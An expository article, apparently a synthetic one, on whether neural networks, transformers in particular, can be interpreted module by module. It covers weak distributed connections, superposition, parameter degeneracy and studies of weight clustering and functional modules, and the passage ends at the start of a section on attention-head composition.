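# Weak, distributed connections in neural networks and the limits of modular interpretation

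## What interpreting a network module by module requires

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets through repeated small corrections. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps by which a trained network turns its input into its output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual aim as decomposing a network and studying its parts in isolation. Studying modules in isolation is feasible only if they interact minimally, as *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, and ordinary training does not guarantee that.

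### The parts of a transformer

Training sets a network's parameters, numbers called weights, which stay fixed afterwards. When the network runs on an input, it computes other numbers, called activations, which vary with the input. The smallest unit, a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a non-linear function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero.

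Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), whose neurons work on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector and leave what was already there in place. This running sum is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

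$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output of layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ is its MLP output.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query matrix acts on the current token's vector, and the key matrix acts on the vectors of the current and earlier tokens. The head gives a large share of its attention to tokens whose keys match the query well. The value matrix then extracts information from these tokens, and the output matrix determines the directions in which that information enters the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the choice of tokens a head copies from can be separated from what it copies, and that the heads' outputs are added together.

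After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. If an experiment raises the average loss by 0.1 nats, the model gives the right token roughly 10% less probability than before.

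The residual stream makes it hard to separate a transformer into modules, because every block adds to it and every later block takes its input from the total. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses an equivalent diagram of the transformer in which each part is connected to all the parts before it. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 connections counting the later head's query, key and value inputs separately. Neither figure includes connections involving MLPs.

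Many of those connections could still be close to zero. Elhage and colleagues note that an attention head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, often a small fraction of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use separate directions and never interact. But they also calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons have to share directions, which is called superposition.

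### Near-decomposability

The standard account of when a system can be studied piece by piece comes from Herbert Simon's 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity". Simon describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

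In a matrix of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, the large entries all fall in blocks, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. The interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track how the rooms affect each other.

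In this model, a module is a set of network parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest, so that one can study the set alone. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) treats decomposability as a matter of degree and concludes that in a nearly decomposable system, one can study the components separately, to some approximation, and then combine them using their known interactions.

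A neural network can satisfy the first half of Simon's condition and fail the second. Every connection across a proposed boundary may be tiny, yet a module's behavior may depend on more than the aggregate of what crosses it. When heat flows between well-insulated rooms, it evens out differences, so the details of the next room matter less over time. In a network, one part sends out a vector, and a later part may respond to one particular direction in it, which an average over the vector would hide. A module also has no time to settle before outside influence arrives, because in a transformer the outside contributions reach each layer in the same pass as the inside ones.

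Heat flow is also linear, unlike neural networks. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's work, notes that causal non-linearity casts doubt on whether one can separate the influences of interconnected subsystems, and that the idea is absent from his 1962 essay. Simon was fairly optimistic that natural systems are nearly decomposable, but he left open how far we understand the world because it has this structure, and how far we see this structure because we fail to notice anything else. The same worry applies to interpretability, because researchers can report only the modules their methods can find.

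Interpreting a network module by module also requires choosing which parts to group. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that neurons and heads, the obvious candidates, often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows how much this choice can change whether a network appears modular. The paper uses a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which removing one group damages task A and spares task B, and removing another does the reverse. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks (not transformers) on 11 cognitive tasks and scored the separation between two unrelated ones. In networks with a smooth, saturating activation function, groups of neurons scored 0.00. Groups of directions, each mixing many neurons, scored 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space and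 0.47 after a more general linear transformation. With a different activation function, groups of neurons alone reached 0.59. So a computation may still be modular even if a search among neurons finds no modules.

### Leaks, and three things called a weak connection

A leak is influence that crosses a proposed module boundary and is missing from the explanation of the module. The term is informal and has no established measure. Suppose a researcher proposes that heads A and B together copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and explains where B attends entirely by what A adds to the residual stream. If twenty other heads also shift B's query, their influence is a leak. Including that influence in the explanation removes the leak but makes the module larger and harder to understand.

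People use "weak" for at least three different quantities, and such an influence can be small by one measure and large by another.

One measure of a connection's strength is the size of a stored weight, a single entry in one of the network's matrices. We learn rather little from it about parts that communicate through the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. If one head writes along (1, 0) and a later head reads along (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation changes both directions to (0.71, 0.71). Every entry is different, but the connection is exactly as strong as before.

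The product of the earlier part's output weights and the later part's input weights stays the same under rotation. Such products are called virtual weights, and researchers compare heads using composition scores built on them. A product can be zero even when the stored weights are large. For example, output weights of (3, 3) and input weights of (3, −3) give 9 − 9 = 0. The product can also be large when every stored weight is small. With 768 dimensions, if every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each output weight has the same sign as its matching input weight, the product is 768 × 0.0025 = 1.92.

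Neither of these quantities involves any data. A measured effect is the change in the output, such as in a logit or the loss, when an experimenter disables a connection and runs the model on some set of texts, so it depends on those texts. A connection with a large product has no effect on texts where the sending part is inactive, while one with a small product can have a large effect if the activation it multiplies is large. Other parts can also mask an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss backup heads, which are normally idle on a task and take over when another head fails. In one study they cite, the compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so a removal test would have shown only about 30% of the original part's contribution.

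### Four hundred weak inputs

Suppose part of a network receives one input of size 1.0 and 400 inputs of size 0.02 each. Removing any one of the weak inputs changes the total by 0.02, or 2% of the strong input, which most people would call negligible.

If all 400 weak inputs have the same sign, they add up to 400 × 0.02 = 8.0. The strong input, at 1.0, is then one ninth of what the part receives, and an explanation that mentions only it is badly wrong. If the signs are random and independent, the weak inputs mostly cancel. Each has a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004, so their sum has a variance of 400 × 0.0004 = 0.16 and a typical size of √0.16 = 0.4. Leaving them out is still a sizeable error, but the strong input is usually larger than their sum.

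The weak inputs can outweigh the strong one even when their signs don't all agree. If 240 are positive and 160 negative, the surplus of 80 contributes 1.6, which is more than the strong input. With four times as many weak inputs of the same size, the sum for agreeing signs quadruples, while the typical sum for random signs only doubles.

Weak connections can have a large combined effect if their contributions mostly have the same sign. The weights alone don't determine whether they do, because each contribution is a weight times an activation. Suppose 200 of the weak connections have a weight of +0.02 and 200 have a weight of −0.02. On texts that activate all 400 sending units at 1.0, the contributions cancel exactly. On texts that activate only the units with positive weights, also at 1.0, the contributions add up to 4.0. A researcher who tested only the first kind of text would report a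 clean module, which would be correct for those texts but not for the second kind.

Testing connections one at a time does not solve this problem. If a part only adds its inputs, the joint effect can be recovered by summing the individual changes with their signs. This fails when the part has a threshold. Suppose the part switches on only when its total input exceeds 5, and all 400 weak inputs are positive, bringing the total to 9.0. Removing any one weak input leaves 8.98 and the part stays on, so the measured effect is zero in all 400 tests. But removing all the weak inputs together leaves 1.0, and the part switches off.

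None of this shows that real networks have weak inputs that agree, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give one reason to think they might. They argue that playing a game such as Go well takes a heavy-tailed set of rules, in which any small number of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. If a network has learned something of this kind, its many minor contributions are part of its skill. Their argument rests on the complexity of the task rather than on measurements of any network's connections.

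### Testing a proposed module

To ablate a part, an experimenter removes its contribution by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over a set of texts, and looks at how the output changes. Zero is simpler, but the average keeps the model closer to its usual states.

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a part's activation on one input with the activation the same part had on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter saves activations from "The Louvre is in" and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", to find which parts move the answer from Rome towards Paris.

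A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose to explain one behaviour. The most studied circuit, in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything outside it. For the GPT-2 circuit, researchers usually measure it by dividing the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong names by the full model's. If the difference is 3.0 in the full model and 2.4 in the circuit alone, faithfulness is 80%.

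A circuit can get a high score despite leaks. Miller and colleagues note that ablation with an average deletes only the information that varies across the chosen texts and keeps whatever is constant. If the 400 weak inputs add up to 8.0 on every text in the set, replacing each with its average leaves the 8.0 in place, and the circuit passes the test despite the leak. Keeping the 8.0 is defensible because a constant contribution acts like a fixed offset, but it may be constant only on those texts. Setting the inputs to zero would remove the 8.0 and show its effect, but it would also push the model into states that it may never reach in normal use.

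Patching has a similar limitation, because it detects only what differs between the two inputs. In a programming task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copied the name, although the model needed that part to do the task.

These choices matter enough that Miller and colleagues think published faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure.

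Faithfulness also does not show whether the intact model depends on the circuit, because other parts may compensate when it is removed, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out. Arora and colleagues therefore pair it with completeness, which they measure by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that none of the behaviour survives without it. If a circuit scores 1 on both, the circuit and the rest of the model can each produce the behaviour alone.

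## Where weak connections come from and how little the weights cluster

The 400 weak inputs in the earlier arithmetic were hypothetical, but we have several reasons to expect something like them in real networks. Before training, every weight is a small random number, so each part of a network already has some influence on every later part it can reach. For modules to form, training would have to remove or greatly weaken most of those connections.

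### No cost for a connection

Training changes each weight according to how strongly a small change in it would affect the loss, so a weight that makes no difference to the loss stays roughly at its initial value. Because the ordinary loss does not penalize the number of connections, useless connections tend to remain unless they do harm.

Developers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (L2 regularisation), which shrinks weights without removing them. The penalty pushes each weight toward zero in proportion to the weight's size, so the push weakens as the weight gets smaller. Squaring also makes the penalty lower when a connection is spread across many small weights. Suppose a neuron must receive a total input of 1.0, and 100 other neurons all carry the required signal. A single weight of 1.0 adds 1.0 to the penalty, while a hundred weights of 0.01 deliver the same total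 input and add only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Under an L1 penalty, which sums absolute values instead of squares, both arrangements add 1.0.

A brain, by contrast, has to build and maintain every connection. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues cite Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) and consider it plausible that the pressure to minimise connections causes modularity in biological systems. For this reason, they deleted most of the weights in many of their test networks. Other researchers have penalised connections during training.

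### One stream for every layer

In transformers, the shared residual stream is another cause of weak connections. In GPT-2 small, the last layer's attention block takes as input the sum of 23 vectors: the token's initial vector and the outputs of the 22 earlier blocks.

Elhage and colleagues observed that two heads can easily use separate directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, however, each head can write to up to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the 12 heads in a single layer can fill it. The model has 144 heads, so they have to share dimensions unless most use far fewer than they could.

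Chance alone also produces a good deal of overlap. On average, a random vector in 768 dimensions has 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length within any 64 perpendicular directions. A head that read from 64 such directions chosen at random would therefore pick up an unrelated vector at √(1/12), or about 29%, of its length. Training can reduce this overlap, but there is pressure to do so only where the overlap raises the loss.

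### Superposition

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a direction or unit in a network's activity that stands for one recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French. Features are in superposition when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, start from a toy model in which the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

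$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input (zero if the feature is absent) and $w_i$ is its direction. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some directions must overlap. Suppose every direction has length 1. A later part that reads along $w_1$ then receives

$$f_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} f_i \,(w_1 \cdot w_i)$$

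The first term is the feature it needs, and the sum is interference from all the other features present on that input.

Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. If we rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first component of the other. The squares of that vector's 768 components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/768, and a typical component has a size of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. If a feature and 100 others are all present at strength 1.0, and the overlaps have random signs, the interference with that feature is typically √100 × 0.036 = 0.36, over a third of its own strength. If the overlaps all had the same sign, the interference would be 3.6.

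Interference does much less damage when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. With two other features present instead of 100, the typical interference is 0.05, which a neuron with a threshold can filter out. Sparsity even allows two features to share a single dimension, with one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative one. If the two rarely occur together, they can be recovered separately by one neuron that responds only to positive values and another that responds only to negative values. Shi and colleagues note that the error of such a readout becomes a vanishing fraction of the variance as the features become sparser, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An attention head's value matrix reads the stream linearly, with no threshold, so it passes on any interference in what it reads.

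A network can therefore store many more features for a small increase in error, and trained toy models do represent more features than they have dimensions. In a real language model the features are usually unknown, so the amount of overlap is harder to establish. Trained directions also need not be random, so 0.036 is only a guide to the overlap expected by chance. Finding neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs isn't enough to show superposition, because perpendicular feature directions that aren't aligned with the neurons produce the same responses without it.

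Anyone looking for modules will therefore find a small virtual weight between almost every earlier feature and almost every later one, whether or not the two are related. Researchers call the irrelevant or harmful weights interference weights.

Splitting a layer into separate clusters also reduces the number of features it can represent in superposition. Golechha and colleagues argue this in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, a layer of 40 dimensions has room for about e⁴⁰ such directions, or 2 × 10¹⁷, while four separate clusters of 10 dimensions have room for 4 × e¹⁰, or about 88,000. The omitted constants are large, so these figures illustrate only the rate of growth. Golechha and colleagues present the reduction as an advantage for interpreters,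 who would have fewer possible features to search. It is also a reason to expect a network to use the whole layer unless something prevents it.

### Parameters that take no part in the computation

The extra connections described so far all have some effect, even if it is useless or harmful, but a network can also contain large weights that have no effect at all. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that many of a network's parameters play no part in its computation and may obscure its structure. They call a network degenerate if many different settings of its parameters implement the same function.

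Suppose two neurons always have the same activation *a*, and a later neuron receives input from them through weights *w₁* and *w₂*. Its input from the pair is (*w₁* + *w₂*)*a*, which depends only on the sum of the weights. The weight pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) therefore all give the later neuron the same input. A researcher reading the weights would find one connection in the first case, two in the second, and two very strong ones in the third.

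This is a simple case of linear dependence between activations, the first of three sources of degeneracy that Bushnaq and colleagues identify. The second is linear dependence between the gradients passed back to a layer during training. If a certain direction in a layer's output has no effect downstream, for example, the weights that write in that direction can take any value. The third is several neurons switching on for exactly the same inputs, because they then behave like one linear function on those inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect this list to be complete.

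Attention heads are degenerate because their architecture lets different weights compute the same function. A head's output and value matrices affect what it copies only through their product, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes nothing. In GPT-2 small, this matrix is 64 × 64, which gives each head 4,096 degrees of freedom that don't affect what it computes. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying the product, but they have no equally simple remedy for degeneracies that depend on the data.

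If $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_{\text{free}}$ the number of independent ways to vary them without changing the function, the effective number of parameters is $N - N_{\text{free}}$. In practice, a researcher also wants to ignore changes that barely matter, and then the count depends on the tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a single parameter with loss

$$L(w) = c^2 w^2 + w^4$$

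where $c$ is very small, say 0.01. At *w* = 0.1 the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second is 10⁻⁴, so the first is negligible. At *w* = 0.001 the first is 10⁻¹⁰ and the second only 10⁻¹², so now the first dominates. By the same logic, a weak connection can be noise to a researcher who accepts an error of 1% and a real part of the computation to one who accepts an error of 0.01%. Bushnaq and colleagues say that choosing the tolerance is still an open problem. One of their suggestions is to use the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starts.

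Degeneracy could also favour modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics which predicts that training is biased towards more degenerate solutions, and they give a heuristic argument that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate. If both hold, training is mildly biased towards modular networks even though the loss has no term that rewards modularity. However, the theory applies directly only at the lowest possible loss, which real networks rarely reach.

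### Clustering the weights

To find out whether trained networks divide into groups, Filan and colleagues turned them into graphs. Each neuron becomes a point, and each weight between neurons in adjacent layers becomes an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight. After dividing the neurons into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, they score the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

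$W(X_i, \bar{X_i})$ is the total strength of the edges between cluster $i$ and the rest of the network. $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the total strength of the edges attached to each neuron in the cluster. If a cluster's volume is 100 and edges leading outside account for 30 of that, the cluster adds 0.3 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of edge strength that leaves a cluster. This share would be zero for perfectly separate modules. With the 12 clusters that Filan and colleagues normally used, it would be 11/12, or 92%, if every neuron had equally strong connections to all the clusters.

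Finding the best division is computationally infeasible for networks of this size, so they used spectral clustering. This method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to assign each neuron a position, placing strongly connected neurons near each other. It then groups neurons by position.

They compared each trained network with 50 copies (100 for the largest networks) in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Because the copies have exactly the same weights as the trained network, if the trained network has a lower n-cut, the difference must come from how the weights are arranged.

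The table gives the share of edge strength leaving a cluster, calculated from the reported average n-cuts. The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to classify images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other networks are convolutional, a design for images, and their clusters consist of channels rather than single neurons. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs. Pruning means continuing training while gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero, and dropout means switching off a random portion of neurons at each training step.

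| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 84% | 85% |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout and pruned | 70% | 77% |
| MLP, MNIST, L1 penalty and pruned | 84% | 23% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 53% | 66% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24% | 24% |

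In the first three rows, all five networks of each kind had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their shuffled copies. All six ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested also clustered significantly more than their copies. Clustering above chance is therefore common, at least in image networks. But in most of the table, well over half of the edge strength leaves the cluster. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same line of work, calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In its CIFAR-10 results, only one of ten pruned networks clustered more than all of its shuffled copies, and five clustered less than all of theirs.

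The low figures for ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 are not very encouraging, since the figures for the shuffled copies are almost as low. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception's score to its architecture, which has separate branches. Depth may also lower the score, because a cluster of several neighbouring layers contains many edges whatever those layers compute. A similar effect could explain why the MLPs showed no significant clustering when Filan and colleagues divided them into only two clusters. The n-cut was very low (around 17% of edge strength left a cluster), but it was just as low in the shuffled copies.

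The L1 row has the largest gap in the table, with the trained network harder to divide into modules than a random arrangement of weights of the same sizes. The random arrangement would be easy to divide, but training arranged the weights so that they connected nearly everything, which shows that having few connections does not guarantee modules.

There is better evidence that learning itself produces some clustering. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks failed to learn the labels, and their n-cut stayed at its starting level. With 3,000 such images, the networks without dropout could memorise the labels. After pruning, all ten of these networks were more clustered than their shuffled copies. So the clusters come from learning something, not from repeated weight updates alone.

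In another experiment, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. It could do this by recognising the digits separately and then combining the results. In the pruned networks, 71% of edge strength left a cluster, against 77% in the shuffled copies. When the two digits in each image matched and the network only had to name the digit, the difference was only 1 percentage point. This fits the idea that separable tasks produce separable networks, although the effect was much smaller for pruned networks trained on pairs of clothing images.

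Filan and colleagues also tried starting networks with modular weights. They randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the initial weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6, which kept the average size unchanged. After the usual training and pruning, the share of edge strength leaving a cluster was 48%, compared with 74% for an ordinary start, and accuracy did not suffer. The digit task therefore has much more modular solutions that ordinary training doesn't reach. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

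An n-cut ignores the signs of the weights, so it cannot distinguish 400 weak connections that reinforce each other from 400 that cancel. Like any score based on weights alone, it also uses no data. In the degenerate example above, (1, 0) and (10, −9) would get very different scores even though they are the same network.

A low n-cut also doesn't show that a cluster has a function. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) tested clusters for importance (how much the network's performance depends on the cluster) and coherence (how consistently its neurons are associated with the same input features), comparing them with random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. Clustering found important and coherent groups, but not every cluster met these criteria.

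### Training networks to cluster

Golechha and colleagues use a simpler score for a single weight matrix. They divide its input neurons and its output neurons into *k* clusters each, pair the clusters up, and calculate the share of squared weight that lies inside the pairs:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \; \mathbb{I}(i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster})}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Perfect modules score 1, and a random division scores about 1/*k*. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 with two clusters, *C* was about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. The score fell as the number of clusters rose. The reported results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, were similar.

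Because *C* squares the weights, it gives weak connections little influence, which makes it a lenient test of modularity. If a cluster has one internal weight of 1.0 and 400 weights of 0.02 coming in from outside, the squares sum to 1.0 inside and 400 × 0.0004 = 0.16 outside. *C* is then 1/1.16, or 0.86, which looks like a fairly clean module. Measured by absolute value, as in the n-cut, only 1.0 out of 9.0, or 11%, of the weight is inside. The trained networks scored poorly even on *C*.

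Golechha and colleagues then added *C* to the training objective. They chose the clusters in advance, usually four equal blocks of neurons per layer, and trained the network to concentrate its weight inside them. Their one-layer transformer for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) became completely clustered and still solved its task, so connections between clusters were unnecessary for that problem.

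Clustering also made circuits smaller. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognising it and counted the parameters left. The circuits in the ordinary network were on average 61% larger than those in the clustered one. The circuits themselves must have changed, because the connections that the training suppressed make up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, too few to account directly for the difference. This is a real gain for interpreters, although the researchers measured it only on simple image networks.

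The researchers had hoped that the clusters would also specialise. To test this, they ran networks with only one cluster switched on, to see whether that cluster was sufficient for a task, and with only one cluster switched off, to see whether it was necessary. In the CIFAR-10 network, some clusters were both sufficient and necessary, and one handled nearly everything needed to recognise trucks. But arbitrary blocks of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in classes. In a version of Google's Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by type of question with or without the extra training, and the clustered model performed worse.

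The results for GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, were mixed. With only one cluster of a middle layer switched on, the clustered model got about 80% of the test samples wrong, considerably more than the ordinary model. Only one or two of the four clusters could solve most samples, whereas in the ordinary model three or four could often each solve the same sample. The clusters therefore divided the work to some extent, but none had a recognisable subject. The clustering also covered only the MLP matrices, so the attention blocks could still mix information from different clusters.

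A cluster can therefore be fairly isolated without doing what a person would recognise as a single task. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail. If the clusters specialise in ways that don't match school subjects or types of chemistry question, tests based on those categories will miss the specialisation.

### Finding modules by what they do

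The opposite approach begins with a task and looks for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that grouping neurons can miss functional modules because a neuron may do little more than pass a signal along. Two tasks can use the same neuron but compute its input with entirely different weights, and clustering neurons would then treat two separate computations as one shared unit.

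Csordás and colleagues train a mask over the weights of a trained network. The weights stay fixed, and the mask either keeps each one or sets it to zero. They optimise the mask for performance on one task, with a penalty for every weight it keeps, so that it drops the weights the task doesn't need. They then invert the mask, removing exactly the weights the task required, and measure what the network can still do.

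They looked for two properties that a modular network should have. It should use different weights for different functions, and it should reuse the same weights whenever it needs the same function again. To test the first, they trained networks to either add or multiply two-digit numbers, depending on an extra input. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation.

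To test the second property, they gave networks two separate pairs of numbers and had them add each pair. A well-organised network would learn addition once and use it for both pairs. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the weights needed for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. In a feedforward network, accuracy after the removal was 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second. The networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights.

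This is strong evidence of modularity if a module is something one can study alone, because each adder works without the other. But the modularity is of limited help to an interpreter, who would have to analyse both adders because an explanation of one doesn't cover how the other works. Csordás and colleagues suspect that ordinary networks can't easily route data from different places to a shared component, since the same weights have to move the data and transform it.

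Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. When the researchers removed the weights that only one class needed, accuracy fell sharply on that class but only slightly on the others. Without the aeroplane-specific weights, the networks tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. The researchers had expected image networks to rely heavily on shared features, so finding class-specific weights surprised them.

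Mask training may create the module it finds. Golechha and colleagues mention that Wortsman and colleagues (2020) took a network with random, untrained weights and, for each of several tasks, found a subnetwork that performed well. Nobody would say that the random network already contained modules for those tasks, so a mask's good performance is, by itself, weak evidence that the full network works the same way. Inverted masks are more convincing because they show that the intact network loses one ability and keeps another when the subnetwork is removed. But as Csordás and colleagues point out, inversion works only for tasks with entirely separate weights, so it cannot reveal much about modules that partly overlap.

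### Functional modules in language models

Graph clustering is hard to apply to transformers. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 research post, points out that there is no good way to draw an attention block as a graph, because the links between tokens depend on the text and their number depends on the text's length. The post also looked for a bottleneck where modules might pass on a compact summary of their results. The residual stream makes a bottleneck hard to find too, because the input is always part of the sum and no layer has to compress everything.

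The post then compared the activations that ten texts produced in two of Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The texts were four news articles, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code. In some layers, activations were similar among the papers and among the pieces of code, but not very similar among the news articles. The post reports no strong evidence for or against modularity. Ten texts is a very small sample, and similar activations could simply reflect similar vocabulary.

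The post also describes a more demanding test, in which a model stripped of everything except the parts responsible for writing code should continue a passage of Shakespeare with code. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) attempts a milder version, pruning models from four families in 50 steps to damage one ability while retaining another. Pruning could damage performance on code more than performance on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and vice versa. Separating Python from code in general was harder, as one would expect if programming languages share many of the same mechanisms. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa models were more separable than Pythia models, so modularity seems to vary between families of broadly similar models. Removing neurons from MLP blocks worked better than removing them from attention heads.

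These are real differences between parts of ordinary language models, and no one trained the models to have them. But selective pruning measures which neurons matter more for one ability than for another. A neuron that contributes a little to everything would remain after pruning, and these are the neurons that make a module hard to study alone.

More recent work looks for modules without naming the abilities first. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2023), who study what they call emergent modularity, among those who found neurons responsible for distinct functions. It adds that the sets of neurons earlier work found for different functions overlapped considerably. Its own method groups neurons and texts at the same time, starting from a table of each neuron's average activation on each text. It divides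 the neurons into *K* groups and the texts into *K* matching groups, using a score that rises as each group of neurons becomes more active on its own texts. A second term in the score prevents groups from becoming very small. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the group that improves the score most, does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing changes.

In three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method scored higher than five standard clustering methods. With ten groups in the largest model, it scored 25.2, compared with 16.9 for the best alternative. Each group of neurons was clearly more active on its own texts than on the others, and Yu and colleagues report that the groups capture more meaningful differences in subject matter than the standard methods' groups do. This is the most direct evidence here that neurons across a whole modern language model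 divide by topic.

It is weaker evidence that the groups are modules. The method assigns every neuron to exactly one group, which Yu and colleagues describe as a simplification, so the result cannot show the overlap seen in earlier studies. The method would also find *K* groups in a table of random numbers, and each group would be more active on its own texts, because the algorithm maximises that activity. The link between the groups and subject matter is therefore stronger evidence than the pattern of activity.

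Yu and colleagues interpret low activity outside the matching groups as minimal interaction between modules. But slightly active neurons can still have a large effect, and the score does not depend on the weights between neurons. The method could also miss modules that are not made of whole neurons, like those Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

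## Measuring how strongly attention heads connect

Another way to look for structure in a transformer is to measure how closely the directions in which an earlier attention head writes to the residual stream match those from which a later head reads. Researchers rank all pairs of heads by this measure and take the top pairs as candidates for closer study. They then overlook the remaining pairs, including any with weak connections that matter only in combination.

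### Three ways for one head to affect another

A head reads the stream through its query, key and value matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's query. In K-composition, it changes which tokens match that query. In V-composition, it changes what the later head copies from the tokens it attends to.

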